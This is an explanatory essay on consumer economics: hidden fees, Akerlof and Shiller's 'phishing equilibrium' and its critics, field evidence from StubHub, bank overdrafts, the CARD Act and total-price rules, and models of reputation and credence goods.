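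Comparison sites and standard price formats are meant to reduce confusion by showing total prices. Pricewatch eventually ranked offers by price including shipping, which Ellison and Ellison thought was working, although buyers who wanted faster delivery still had to search each website. Standard formats can backfire if they cover only part of the market. Gamp and Krähmer describe a 2012 model by Michele Piccione and Spiegler in which making the simpler price formats even easier to compare can lead firms to switch to the confusing ones and raise average prices. Making every format easier to compare helps buyers in that model. In Gamp and Krähmer's own model, even a rule that covers the whole market can do harm, because naive buyers can compare prices more easily but still cannot judge quality. Gamp and Krähmer favor minimum quality standards instead.

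## The phishing equilibrium: the claim that every weakness will be exploited

The models of hidden fees and confusing prices each describe a particular kind of market. Akerlof, who analysed the market for lemons, and his fellow economist Robert Shiller make a broader claim in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They argue that wherever people have a weakness that a business can profit from, some business will exploit it. They admire free markets and don't blame the problem on bad people. In their view, most businesspeople play by the rules, but competition still pushes them into trickery.

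They took the word "phishing" from internet fraud and widened it to cover any way of getting people to do things that benefit the phisher but not themselves. A "phool" is anyone who gets caught, for whatever reason. Their argument has four premises:

1. People have weaknesses that lead them to choose against their own interests.
2. Businesses can make more than the usual profit from some of these weaknesses.
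3. New businesses can enter any profitable line of trade, so chances of unusual profit do not stay unused for long.
4. Firms that refuse to exploit a weakness lose business to firms that do.

The first three premises imply that someone will exploit every profitable weakness. The fourth adds that decent firms will have to join in. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium and compare it to supermarket checkout lines, which are usually about the same length because each arriving shopper joins the shortest one. People starting businesses likewise pick the most profitable openings, including those that depend on customers' mistakes, until no unusually profitable ones remain.

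Slot machines fit the claim that every weakness will be exploited. The first ones sold goods such as chewing gum and chocolate. Gambling versions appeared around 1893, and by 1899 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that almost every saloon had up to half a dozen. They largely disappeared from public life only when regulators intervened.

### Misinformed, mistaken or tempted

An "information phool" acts on information that someone designed to mislead. The book's example is shareholders in the energy company Enron, which booked the profits it expected from an investment as soon as it made the investment. Its accounts later became fraudulent.

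A "psychological phool" may have all the facts. Some misread their situation because of a bias, while others see it clearly but let emotion overrule their judgment. Mollie, a Las Vegas gambler whom Natasha Schüll of MIT interviewed, knew she would lose but kept pressing the button until her money ran out.

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied more than 7,500 members of health clubs around Boston. Most chose a monthly contract that renewed automatically, and 80 percent of those would have spent less if they had paid per visit. The difference was about $600 a year, out of average payments of $1,400. All 83 clubs that offered such contracts let members cancel in person, but only 7 let them cancel by phone. Akerlof and Shiller attribute the choice of contract to a bias, overoptimism about exercise. A critical review in the Claremont Review of Books suggests that members may want a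 contract because they go more often when a visit costs nothing extra. Members who knowingly choose a contract for that reason are not making a mistake.

Only some of these people are victims of deception. Enron's shareholders were, and so are gym members whose clubs knowingly profit from their overoptimism. Mollie had no false belief about the odds, and neither did Richard Cialdini's customers. Cialdini paid for college by reselling used cars, and he arranged for several buyers to arrive at the same time. Each buyer worried, correctly, that someone else might take the car. In *Fraud, Fools, And Financial Markets* (2015), Shiller himself lists being manipulated, deceived and "passively tempted" as separate ways people come to buy things that are bad for them.

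### Credit ratings before 2008

The book's most important case of deception concerns the agencies that rate how likely bonds are to default. Investors could trust these ratings for decades, when bonds were simple and the agencies earned their money from book sales and small fees. Then investment banks began paying the agencies to rate complicated securities built from mortgages, many of them bad loans. An agency that gave a low rating could expect no more deals from that bank. Investors still trusted the ratings because they had been reliable. Akerlof and Shiller call this "reputation mining" because the firms were using up a good name to sell worse products.

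Competition puts pressure on honest firms. Suppose a bank can put together a sound bond for $99 and a risky one for $80, and investors will pay $100 for any bond with the top rating. The bank earns $1 on the sound bond and $20, less the cost of the rating, on the risky one. It could even sell the risky bond for $95, which would appear to give investors a better return than a sound bond at $99 or more. A bank that sells only sound bonds cannot match that price without losing money, and an agency that refuses to rate the risky bond highly loses the fee to one that agrees.

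Whether this was deception depends on what the people selling the bonds and ratings knew. In *Phools and Their Money*, a review for the website Econlib, Kling points out that many of the banks that created mortgage securities also kept them, which suggests self-deception. If sellers and buyers made the same mistake, the sellers did not deceive the buyers. However, a bank can be left holding bad securities even if some of its employees knew they were bad, so this evidence does not clear everyone involved.

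Critics also dispute how free the market was. Kling notes that regulators had given the rating agencies their central role, and Gary Galles, in a review for the Independent Institute, adds that government barriers protected the existing agencies from competitors. New agencies might have been more accurate, as Galles expects. But if the banks had also chosen and paid the new agencies, the banks would have had more places to seek a generous rating.

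### Cinnabon

Rich and Greg Komen founded Cinnabon in Seattle in 1985. They placed their bakeries in airports and shopping malls, where people with time to spare would smell the cinnamon. Each roll has 880 calories, which customers could find out, but not easily. By the time Akerlof and Shiller wrote about it in *Phishing for Phools*, Cinnabon had more than 750 bakeries in over 30 countries. They argue that if the Komens hadn't come up with the idea, someone else would eventually have had a similar one.

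Kling answers that "nobody confuses iced cinnamon rolls with kale salad", and that most people who walk past a Cinnabon do not stop. He is right that Cinnabon's appeal is mostly temptation, but the calorie count is a partial exception. A customer who guesses that a roll has 400 calories, and would have walked on if she had known it has 880, buys it because of a false belief. If Cinnabon knows that many customers make this mistake, it is deceiving them about the calories, though not about whether the roll is healthy.

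The two cases call for different remedies, because an accurate rating would have protected a bond investor, but a label does not help someone who already knows what is in the roll.

### Who judges what a buyer really wants

Akerlof and Shiller describe people as having two sets of tastes. One reflects what is good for them, and the other, pictured as a monkey on the shoulder, determines what they actually buy. The image comes from experiments in which researchers taught capuchin monkeys to trade with money. The monkeys loved fruit snacks filled with marshmallow. Akerlof and Shiller expect that the monkeys would end up malnourished, addicted and ill if human businesses could sell them whatever they would buy.

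They use this distinction to reinterpret the theorem that, under certain conditions, a competitive market is efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. They accept the theorem but say the market is efficient only at satisfying the monkey's tastes.

This requires a way to tell the two sets of tastes apart. Akerlof and Shiller say we can see people making decisions that "NO ONE COULD POSSIBLY WANT", such as those that leave them obese or lying awake over their bills. David Gordon, in *Phishing for Phools* (*The Austrian*, 2016), objects that this confuses a choice with its consequences. Someone who eats dessert would rather not gain weight, but may still prefer the dessert and the weight to having neither. Gordon also quotes Akerlof and Shiller's statement that the easy availability of tobacco is itself "the basic phish" of smokers,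 which would mean that a shop can phish its customers just by stocking cigarettes.

Tabarrok, in *Review of Phishing for Phools*, asks who decides which wants are genuine. Akerlof and Shiller treat the sweets at the front of a supermarket as a trap for people who came for milk and eggs, but Tabarrok goes to the supermarket hoping to find something unexpected. Kling likewise wants an objective way to distinguish satisfying customers from manipulating them, but finds only Akerlof and Shiller's disapproval of fatty food.

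These objections are strong against the Cinnabon example but weaker against others. Mollie attended Gamblers Anonymous, which showed that she wanted to stop gambling, so no economist had to decide that for her. Deception can be judged more simply, by asking whether the buyer would have made the same choice if she had known the relevant fact. Investors who wanted safe bonds and got risky ones did not get what they themselves wanted. The dispute over true interests therefore affects the book's claims about temptation much more than its claims about deception.

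Don Boudreaux, in a review quoted by the blog Farmer Hayek, argues instead that people who choose badly for themselves will not choose well when the government lets them choose for others. He also points out that governments run lotteries. This is a reason to doubt regulation as a remedy, but not a reason to think that sellers exploit fewer weaknesses than Akerlof and Shiller claim. Akerlof and Shiller themselves devote a chapter to how politicians exploit voters.

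### How common the problem is

The book supports its general claim with many cases, but these cannot show how much of ordinary trade involves trickery, and Akerlof and Shiller never try to measure that. Some of their figures also measure something other than trickery. According to a review in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, they report that about one in three car buyers pays $2,000 more than the lowest price the salesman would have accepted. These buyers lost money by failing to bargain, but they need not have believed anything false. The reviewer also doubts that it matters much if the Sunkist brand name led people to buy too many oranges, but accepts that more is at stake with cars and credit cards.

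Tabarrok adds that a weakness may affect only some customers. Akerlof and Shiller note that about half of Americans say they always pay their credit card bills in full, and they treat the other half as less conscientious. Tabarrok replies that many people borrow sensibly, such as to buy a car they need for work.

Kling argues that the sweeping version of the claim cannot be right. If sellers exploited every weakness, the safest policy would be to buy nothing, yet most trades benefit both sides. He also complains that Akerlof and Shiller give no criteria for predicting which markets will have the most phishing. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review* (2017), likes the central idea but has the same complaint, and asks how anyone could detect how much phishing a market contains.

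### Businesses that sell protection

Premise 3 applies to honest businesses too. Galles argues that if phishing is harmful, entrepreneurs can also make money by protecting people from it, so they will stop every trick whose harm exceeds the cost of stopping it.

Suppose a hidden fee costs 1,000 naive buyers $20 each, and a warning service would cost $5,000 to run. Galles's reasoning implies that the service should exist, because it would save buyers $20,000. It would need $5 from each buyer to cover its costs. But naive buyers don't know about the fee and see no reason to pay for a warning, while those who already suspect a fee have less need of the service. Buyers can also pass the warning on to friends for free. The service might charge sellers instead, but then it would depend on the firms it was supposed to check, as did the rating agencies that sold protection from bad bonds.

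Protection against deception sells when buyers know they need it, and *Consumer Reports* is a successful example. But protection can be worth more than it costs without anyone being able to make a living by providing it.

Gordon thinks the possibility of exposure is enough to refute the idea of an equilibrium. A golf teacher who falsely promises to take 20 strokes off your game may lose his customers when they find out. Gordon says he only needs to show that this can happen, not how often it does. But that isn't enough, because exposure must also be profitable, and it wasn't in the hotel example when eight in ten guests were naive.

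Herley and Florêncio's *A Profitless Endeavor* argues that in literal phishing, email fraudsters compete for a limited supply of victims. Because entry is open, new fraudsters keep arriving until the average one earns no more than he could elsewhere. Low earnings from deception therefore don't mean that it is about to end.

### Whether decent firms must join in

According to Akerlof and Shiller, "even firms guided by those with real moral integrity" will usually have to phish to survive. Galles replies that many owners would accept a lower return to earn their money honestly. This weakens the claim that everyone must take part, but an exploitable weakness can still attract someone, since one unscrupulous owner may be enough.

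An honest firm suffers more when it competes with dishonest firms for the same customers. The bank selling sound bonds lost investors because the risky bonds looked like a better version of the same product. A salad bar next to a Cinnabon can do well by serving people who want salad. An honest firm might even benefit when other firms cheat. *Phorced to phish* (D'Qrill and Hendricks, 2018) analysed phishing with game theory and found that honest traders can have the advantage in some circumstances.

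Akerlof and Shiller's chapter on resistance also qualifies their claim. According to the Cato review, the chapter's heroes include Harvey Washington Wiley, an early head of what became the US Food and Drug Administration, and Stuart Chase and Frederick Schlink, whose work led to the organisation that publishes *Consumer Reports*. Businesspeople support Better Business Bureaus, which collect customers' complaints and so help honest members act against shoddy competitors. The legal heroes weakened the rule of "buyer beware" after an 1817 Supreme Court case. In that case, a merchant who had learned that the War of 1812 was over bought a large quantity of tobacco from a seller who did not know. When the seller asked about the order, the merchant dodged the question.

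Akerlof and Shiller conclude that people mostly get what they expect when they can measure the quality of what they buy. They think the protections are much weaker against phishing that exploits psychological weaknesses, such as the urge to break a diet. Galles calls this a U-turn, since it largely limits misinformation to goods that are hard to evaluate. The concession may be too generous to markets, because many buyers overlook a hotel's parking charge or a fund's yearly fee even though both are easy to measure.

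### What "profitable" leaves open

In the most prominent favourable review, *Why Free Markets Make Fools of Us* in The New York Review of Books, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) was convinced that phishing happens because of the invisible hand, not in spite of it. But he thought the idea was vague and hard to test. High closing costs on a house exploit people's difficulty with complexity, cigarettes exploit addiction and unrealistic optimism, and credit cards exploit people's neglect of costs that build up over time. Sunstein would study each problem separately and look for a remedy that suits it.

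The formal models show why the general claim is hard to test. When only four hotel guests in ten were naive, hiding the fees was not profitable, even though those four would have overlooked them. Akerlof and Shiller could answer that their claim still holds because exploiting this weakness was not profitable. But then we can learn little from the claim about any particular market until someone works out whether exploiting the weakness would be profitable there. That depends on things the book does not analyse, such as the share of naive buyers and how far the headline price can fall.

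According to Akerlof and Shiller, sellers find weaknesses by searching for anything that sells, often without knowing why it works. Hernandez (2016), in *Are you being taken for a phool?*, gives the example of an advertiser that prints a different discount code in each of two advertisements, counts which code more customers use, and drops the other advertisement. If the remaining advertisement works because it misleads people, the advertiser will keep running it even if nobody at the firm set out to deceive.

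## What happened when hidden fees were revealed, capped or banned

A company can run an experiment to find out whether hiding a fee is profitable. StubHub, a ticket resale website, did this in August 2015, after showing full prices from the start for about two years. It showed a randomly chosen half of its visitors only the sellers' prices, then added its 15 percent fee and any shipping at checkout. These visitors spent about 21 percent more than the others. On September 1, StubHub began adding fees at checkout for everyone.

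### Whether buyers overlook the fee

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) analysed the StubHub test, which covered several million users over ten days. Visitors who saw the fee late were 14 percent more likely to buy something than those who saw it upfront, and those who bought spent 5 percent more. They also chose better seats, especially in the first four rows. Hiding a percentage fee has this effect because it makes an upgrade look cheaper. Moving from a $100 ticket to a $200 one seems to cost another $100, but with the fee it costs $115.

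The data also show where each group dropped out.

| Step | Fee shown from the start | Fee shown at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a ticket after seeing the event page | 23.6% | 28.0% |
| Bought after reaching the final page | 33.4% | 18.5% |

The fee put many people off when it appeared, so not everyone had expected it. Still, enough people paid it to raise sales, and fewer than a quarter went back from checkout to look for another ticket. Everyone who bought knew the total before paying. They made their mistake earlier, when they picked a ticket they might have passed over at its full price. By September, StubHub knew that late fees raised its revenue, but it could not have learned why from the revenue figure alone.

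Some buyers may have expected a fee without working out how much it would add to each ticket. Visitors who saw the fee only at checkout were 56 percent more likely to open several listings, and they had to go to checkout to see each total. This part of the effect is closer to obfuscation than to naivety, which may explain why experience helped so little. People who had visited the site at least ten times still spent 15 percent more when the fee came late, compared with 22 percent for newcomers. Blake and colleagues also followed buyers from the test for the next three months, when everyone saw the fee late. Those who had already seen late fees during the test spent as much per purchase as those who had not. Gabaix and Laibson found that bank customers pay less in fees as they gain experience, but ticket buyers seem to learn much more slowly, if at all.

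In the 2015 test, both groups bought from the same stock of tickets, so one group's purchases could have left fewer for the other. A smaller StubHub test in 2012 avoided this problem by assigning whole soccer matches to one display or the other. People were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets for the 33 matches shown with full prices than for the other 66. With so few matches, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirteen.

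Fees added late in a purchase do not always favor the seller. In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions, half for music CDs and half for Xbox games. They kept the minimum total price the same but split it differently between the opening bid and the shipping charge. A bidder who adds the two together should treat a $4 opening bid with free shipping the same as a $1 opening bid with $3 shipping. According to Blake and colleagues, bidders instead responded more to the listed price than to the shipping charge.

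Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, then varied the size of the shipping charge and whether bidders could see it. Raising a hidden charge increased the seller's revenue, but a seller with a low charge earned more by disclosing it. This would make sense if bidders who see no charge assume a moderate one. If they assume $5, a seller who charges $2 gains by disclosing it, while one who charges $9 gains by hiding it. Such bidders are less trusting than the naive buyers in the hotel example, who expect no fee, but less suspicious than Milgrom's buyers, who take silence to mean the worst. The result also limits the claim that nobody gains by revealing a fee, since sellers with low charges did.

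### Whether sellers choose to reveal it

In September 2018, a few years after StubHub's test, Blake and colleagues checked eleven online marketplaces by hand. Eight added fees late in the purchase, two mixed early and late fees, and only the ticket site SeatGeek included all fees from the start.

Blake and colleagues found no sign in Google searches that StubHub's switch to late fees had drawn people away from SeatGeek or Ticketmaster. They concluded that most of StubHub's extra buyers would otherwise not have bought a ticket at all. Search counts are only a rough guide to sales, but the finding fits the example of the hotel guest who stays at home once she knows the full price. If buyers behave this way, a site that reveals its fees loses customers without its rivals gaining them, whereas the optimistic argument has a site like SeatGeek winning customers from a rival that hides its fees.

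Normann and Wenzel (2019), in *Shrouding add-on information*, studied sellers' decisions to hide or reveal a fee in a laboratory experiment at the University of Düsseldorf. Participants acted as sellers in groups of two or four for 15 rounds. Each chose a headline price from 0 to 10 and whether to hide an extra fee, and computerized buyers bought from the seller with the lowest headline price. If all the sellers hid the fee, it brought in 10 per sale. If at least one seller revealed it, it brought in 5 per sale for those who revealed it and nothing for those who hid it.

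At a given headline price, a seller therefore earns more by hiding its fee only if the chance that all its rivals hide theirs is more than one half. Suppose a seller thinks each rival has a 75 percent chance of hiding its fee. With one rival, that is above one half, so the seller hides its fee too. With three rivals, the chance that all of them hide their fees is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, so the seller reveals its fee.

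| Sellers | Rivals | Sellers' choices to hide | Markets where the fee stayed hidden | Average selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | change each round | 73% | 56% | 2.48 |
| 4 | change each round | 15% | 0% | 0.14 |
| 2 | stay the same | 73% | 62% | 4.36 |
| 4 | stay the same | 29% | 7% | 0.79 |

Sellers often kept the fee hidden in groups of two but almost never in groups of four. In theory, both hiding and revealing the fee were equilibria for any number of sellers, but hiding became riskier as the group grew.

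Pairs of sellers who stayed together also used disclosure to discipline each other. If one seller undercut its rival, the rival could retaliate by revealing the fee, which cost them both money. The threat of disclosure helped these pairs keep headline prices at an average of 4.36, compared with 1.46 among other pairs, who set prices but had no decision to make about the fee.

The experiment reveals little about how buyers learn, because its buyers were computer programs and a single disclosure informed all of them. Wenzel's *Incentives to Unshroud Add-on Information* assumes that buyers learn more as more sellers mention the fee. It adds that if disclosure costs money, extra firms may not steadily reduce hiding. Normann and Wenzel also labeled the two choices A and B because they expected the word "hide" to put people off, so nobody had to decide whether to hide something from a customer.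 Real managers may also be reluctant to hide fees.

In Fehr and Wu's phone markets with six sellers and human buyers, two predictions about prices were largely accurate when the extra features were useful. Sellers gradually cut their headline prices until they were selling the basic phone below cost, and they made their profit on the extras. But they did not charge as much as they could for the extras, because many buyers looked at two or three offers in some detail. Models in which hidden fees rise to a maximum therefore leave out some competition.

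### A half-price offer that did not raise demand

In the hotel example, explaining a fee to a customer made that customer less profitable. *Unshrouding* reports an experiment in Turkey that tested something close to this on real bank customers. Yapi Kredi, one of the country's largest banks, charged 60 percent annual interest on overdrafts, considerably more than credit cards usually cost, and wanted more customers to use overdrafts. From September to December 2012, it texted 108,000 customers who had an overdraft facility but had not used it for at least three months. Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues helped design the messages, which the bank assigned at random. Some offered half off the interest on overdrafts. Others told customers that they could overdraw but did not mention the price, and the rest promoted only debit cards or automatic bill payments.

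About 31 percent of the customers overdrew during the experiment. Customers who got the half-price offer were 1.2 percentage points less likely to overdraw than those whose message mentioned overdrafts without a price. Part of this gap arose because the message without a price increased overdrafts by about 0.9 points compared with messages that did not mention them. Together, the two estimates imply that the half-price offer left demand roughly where it would have been if the bank had not mentioned overdrafts, even though halving a price would normally increase demand.

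Alan and colleagues suggest that the overdraft discount backfired because customers underestimate what overdrafts cost and rarely think about them. In their explanation, a discount reminds customers of the cost, and this outweighs the saving. Combining the offer with a discount on debit card purchases strengthened the effect from 0.7 to 1.7 points, perhaps because it reminded people of the spending that leads to an overdraft. Discounts on the debit card itself did not backfire.

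The effects faded soon after the messages stopped. A rival trying to win customers by warning them about overdraft charges might therefore have to keep paying to repeat the warning, whereas advertising is free in Gabaix and Laibson's model.

The experiment explains why a bank would avoid mentioning the price to its own customers. It does not show whether another bank could have won those customers by mentioning it, which is what Shapiro and his critics disagree about. It also does not show that competition forced Turkish banks to keep quiet about the price. In July 2013 the country's competition authority fined 12 banks for fixing the prices of loans, including overdrafts, and banks that agree on prices have a reason not to advertise them.

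### The credit card law of 2009

The models differ on who gains when a law limits a hidden fee. In the hotel example, lowering the limit from $20 to $15 raised the room rate by $4, so guests as a group saved nothing. Where a floor holds up the headline price, as in Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka's model, buyers keep the whole saving.

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act, or CARD Act, made it possible to compare these predictions. From February 2010, banks could charge fees for exceeding a credit limit only to customers who had agreed to them in advance, and further limits on fees took effect that August. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which the same banks issue in much the same way. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues compared the two kinds of card in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using monthly records of 160 million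 accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012.

Credit card fees fell by $22.58 per account per year, or 1.6 percent of the average balance. Customers with poor credit scores saved $57.69 a year, compared with $7.59 for everyone else. Applied to all US credit card debt, the reduction comes to $11.9 billion a year.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether banks recovered the lost fee revenue in other ways. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of it through higher interest, and they could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a recovery of more than 61 percent. They found no reduction in credit limits or in the amount people borrowed, though their estimate for new accounts was too imprecise to be very useful. The prediction that competition will lead sellers to recover every dollar of a banned fee through other prices therefore failed in this market, at least for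 the two years the data cover.

Banks may recover more of their lost revenue in other markets. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, which found that banks made up about 30 percent of the revenue they lost to a later cap on the fees they collect when customers pay by debit card.

The credit card result is consistent with a price floor but does not prove there was one, because ordinary market power could also have let banks absorb the loss. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a fee limit lowers the total price only if competition is imperfect and customers partly overlook the fee. Under perfect competition, banks have no spare profit to give up. If customers noticed every charge, they would care only about the total, so a bank could replace the lost fee with another charge of the same size without losing business.

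The comparison would miss any increase in interest that banks applied equally to consumer and business cards. But statements by the banks suggest that they expected to bear the cost themselves. JPMorgan's chief executive said the law would reduce its annual profits by up to $750 million, and Bank of America put its cost at $800 million.

The same law also required monthly statements to show how long a debt would last if the customer made only minimum payments, and what payment would clear it in 36 months. The share of customers paying at the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about one two-hundredth of what the limits on fees saved. However, these customers had already chosen a card and run up a debt on it. Disclosure had a much larger effect at StubHub, where people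 saw the total price before they had chosen anything.

### Rules that require a total price

Since May 12, 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has required anyone who displays a price for live-event tickets or short-term lodging to show the total price. StubHub's 2015 display would break this rule. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as allowing the total to leave out government charges and shipping, as long as the seller discloses them before the buyer agrees to pay. The paper also describes a resort page that included a compulsory charge in the nightly rate but did not mention tax. Such a page can comply with the rule and still leave a guest unsure whether she can afford the room.

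California's law, SB 478, took effect in July 2024. It covers most businesses that advertise prices to consumers but does not limit what they charge. According to the California Attorney General's guide to the law, *SB 478*, the listed price must include every mandatory charge, but restaurants may list a fee separately if they display it clearly wherever they show prices. *California's Hidden Fees Law* (Collins, 2026) also mentions exceptions for some government taxes and reasonable shipping costs.

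Rules that require sites to show full prices help companies that want to do so but worry about looking more expensive than their rivals, because the rivals must now show full prices too. The rules don't cover the charges central to Gabaix and Laibson's model, such as hotel parking and minibar drinks. These are optional, so a hotel can still leave them out of the total.

If competition is perfect and there is no price floor, a rule on compulsory charges will move the fee into the headline price without changing the total a guest pays. The only guests who gain are those who would otherwise have booked a room for more than it was worth to them. The rule should therefore reduce the number of bookings more than it reduces the price of each one, as StubHub's results also suggest.

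Airbnb has changed how it displays prices several times, so researchers can compare its prices before and after. It began showing total prices to visitors in the European Union around the start of 2019. Skift (2024), a travel news site, reported that Airbnb would do the same for Californians from July 2024, while other Americans still saw the nightly rate first unless they switched to total prices. Fortune reported that Airbnb extended total prices, excluding taxes, to searches worldwide shortly before the federal rule took effect.

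According to a summary of the research by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, some hosts responded to the European change by cutting their cleaning fees, while others raised their nightly rates and sometimes lost bookings. Hosts who had never charged a separate cleaning fee now looked like better value, and they raised their rates too. They had evidently been losing business to rivals with hidden fees and had been unable to correct this on their own. But their guests may have paid more as a result, so a lower average cleaning fee would not show that guests as a whole saved money.

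Two 2026 studies examine price transparency in short-term rentals. Jiwon Yang's *Regulating Drip Pricing in Platform Markets* looks at how guests and hosts responded to SB 478, and *Clearing the Fog*, by Ginger Zhe Jin, Liad Wagman and Jingyi Xing, looks at guests' welfare. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, summarize both as finding that requiring total prices to be shown shifts fee revenue rather than eliminating it. This agrees with the theory for compulsory charges but differs from what happened to credit card fees. The credit card law made some fees harder to charge at all, whereas a host who can no longer hide a $50 cleaning fee can still add $50 to the price. Guests may still have paid less, because if the host adds only $40, most of the revenue has shifted but the guest saves $10.

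### Whether the number of sellers matters

None of the field studies can show whether more competition would have reduced the deception. StubHub changed its own display, and Yapi Kredi sent messages to its own customers in a market where five banks held more than half of the business. The credit card data come from eight banks under one law. The eBay experiments took place in a market with many sellers, but they varied the shipping charge and its disclosure, not the number of sellers. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare similar markets that had gained or lost sellers for reasons unrelated to how much buyers knew about fees.

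Laboratory experiments that vary the number of sellers have produced mixed results. Normann and Wenzel found much less hiding of fees with four sellers than with two, but in Kalayci's experiments with human buyers, adding a third seller did not make offers simpler. This may be because one honest seller in Normann and Wenzel's market revealed every seller's fee to buyers, whereas a simple offer in Kalayci's did not help buyers understand the other offers.

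Normann and Wenzel mention a market that does not fit their result. Many companies have competed to sell telephone calls to customers who choose a company for each call by dialing a prefix. There are even more tariffs than companies, and prices depend on the destination, time, length of the call and method of payment. Normann and Wenzel suspect that when competition makes one fee harder to hide, firms invent others. The sellers in their study had only one fee to hide and could not invent another.

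## Reputation, warranties and liability as checks on cheating

In Klein and Leffler's model of repeat business, the fear of losing customers keeps a seller honest only if serving them is profitable enough. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, derive the margin this requires.

### The margin that keeps a seller honest

Suppose a good product costs c_H to make and a bad one costs c_L, and buyers cannot tell which they have until they have used it for a year. A seller sells one unit a year at price p, collects the money at the end of the year, and faces an interest rate of r. If it is honest, it earns p − c_H every year, which is worth (p − c_H)/r today. If it cheats, it earns p − c_L once and then has no customers, so cheating is worth (p − c_L)/(1 + r). Honesty pays if

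(p − c_H)/r ≥ (p − c_L)/(1 + r),

which simplifies to the Klein-Leffler condition:

p − c_H ≥ r(c_H − c_L).

Suppose a good product costs $10 to make, an inferior one costs $6, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The seller needs a margin of at least $0.40 on the good product for honesty to be worth as much as cheating. At a price of $10.40, an honest seller earns 40 cents a year forever, which is worth $4 today. A cheat earns $4.40 once, at the end of the year, which is also worth $4 today. If competition pushes the price down to $10, an honest seller earns nothing, while cheating is still worth about $3.64.

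Buyers can keep the price up if they know what the product costs to make. They will realize that a seller charging only $10.20 would do better by cheating, and will refuse to buy at that price. A newcomer therefore cannot win customers by undercutting, and existing sellers keep their margin even though anyone may enter the market. But buyers who choose the cheapest offer remove the reward that keeps sellers honest. And if buyers expect every seller to cheat, nobody buys, and no seller has future business to protect.

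Rasmusen and Perri also explain how sellers can make no profit overall and still have something to lose. Suppose buyers don't know each seller's costs. An efficient seller can show that it means to stay by spending money it cannot recover, for example on an expensive shop. In this example, $4.40 for each unit of yearly sales would be enough, because a fly-by-night seller with the same $6 cost would take in only $4.40 above cost before buyers caught on. The spending uses up the whole value of the honest seller's future margins, but once the money is spent, the seller would still lose 40 cents a year per unit by cheating.

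### Slow discovery, new names and fake reviews

The longer buyers take to discover bad quality, the longer a seller can profit from cheating, so the price must be higher to keep sellers honest. Let c_H and c_L be the unit costs of high and low quality, and r the annual interest rate. If discovery takes n years, the margin must be at least (c_H − c_L)((1 + r)ⁿ − 1). If cheating instead has a probability d of being discovered each year, the margin must be at least r(c_H − c_L)/d.

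| How cheating comes to light | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| Always after one year | $0.40 |
| Always after three years | $1.32 |
| Always after five years | $2.44 |
| With a 50 percent chance each year | $0.80 |
| With a 10 percent chance each year | $4.00 |

No profit margin is large enough to deter cheating if a seller who is caught can easily start again under another name. If buyers trust the new name as much as the old one, exposure costs the seller only the price of a new name. Cheating saves the seller $4 on every unit, so it cheats if a new name costs less than $4 per unit sold, however high the product's price is. Buyers can make starting again more expensive by trusting newcomers less, so that new sellers, including honest ones, have to accept low prices until they have a record.

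Fake reviews weaken reputation by hiding complaints. If invented praise cuts the yearly chance of exposure from 50 to 10 percent, the margin needed to deter cheating rises fivefold. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) cites research on Amazon by Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, who found that fake reviews mislead buyers directly and also erode trust in ratings generally. That loss of trust hurts honest sellers, because a good rating then brings in less business.

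### Repairs that buyers cannot judge

Buyers may never discover some cheating. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term credence good, meaning a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was needed or properly done. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. A garage can overtreat a car by replacing parts that were fine, or undertreat it by doing too little to fix the fault. It can also overcharge, such as by billing for a filter it never fitted. An owner soon discovers undertreatment because the car still doesn't work, but overtreatment fixes the fault and leaves the owner satisfied.

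In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. To find out what prevents such cheating, they ran an experiment with 936 students, who traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers.

In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a small or a large problem, and only the seller could tell which. A small repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while a large repair cost 6 and fixed either kind. Having the problem fixed was worth 10 points to the buyer. Buyers saw each seller's prices for the two repairs before deciding whether to trade, and anyone who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

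Dulleck and colleagues varied four conditions. With liability, sellers had to fix the problem. With verifiability, buyers could see which repair they got, so sellers had to charge the price for that repair. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, but could not see how those sellers had treated others. With competition, buyers could choose among four sellers instead of dealing with one the computer picked.

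| Condition | Buyers who traded | Large problems undertreated | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Competition and verifiability | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Competition and liability | 99% | impossible | 92% |

Competition without liability lowered the average price from 7.1 to 5.4 points and drew more buyers into the market, but it did not reduce cheating. Undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 percent, though the rise could be chance. Buyers earned an average of 1.2 points a round, less than if they had all stayed out. If they had expected the cheating and paid accordingly, they would have been like Akerlof's car buyers, who know the odds and are not deceived. Their losses suggest that many expected better treatment than they got.

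Once sellers were liable, competition worked as the optimistic argument predicts. Buyers paid about the same average price as in the competitive market without liability but earned almost four times as much. Sellers earned 1.2 points a round, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out, so some might eventually leave a real market like this.

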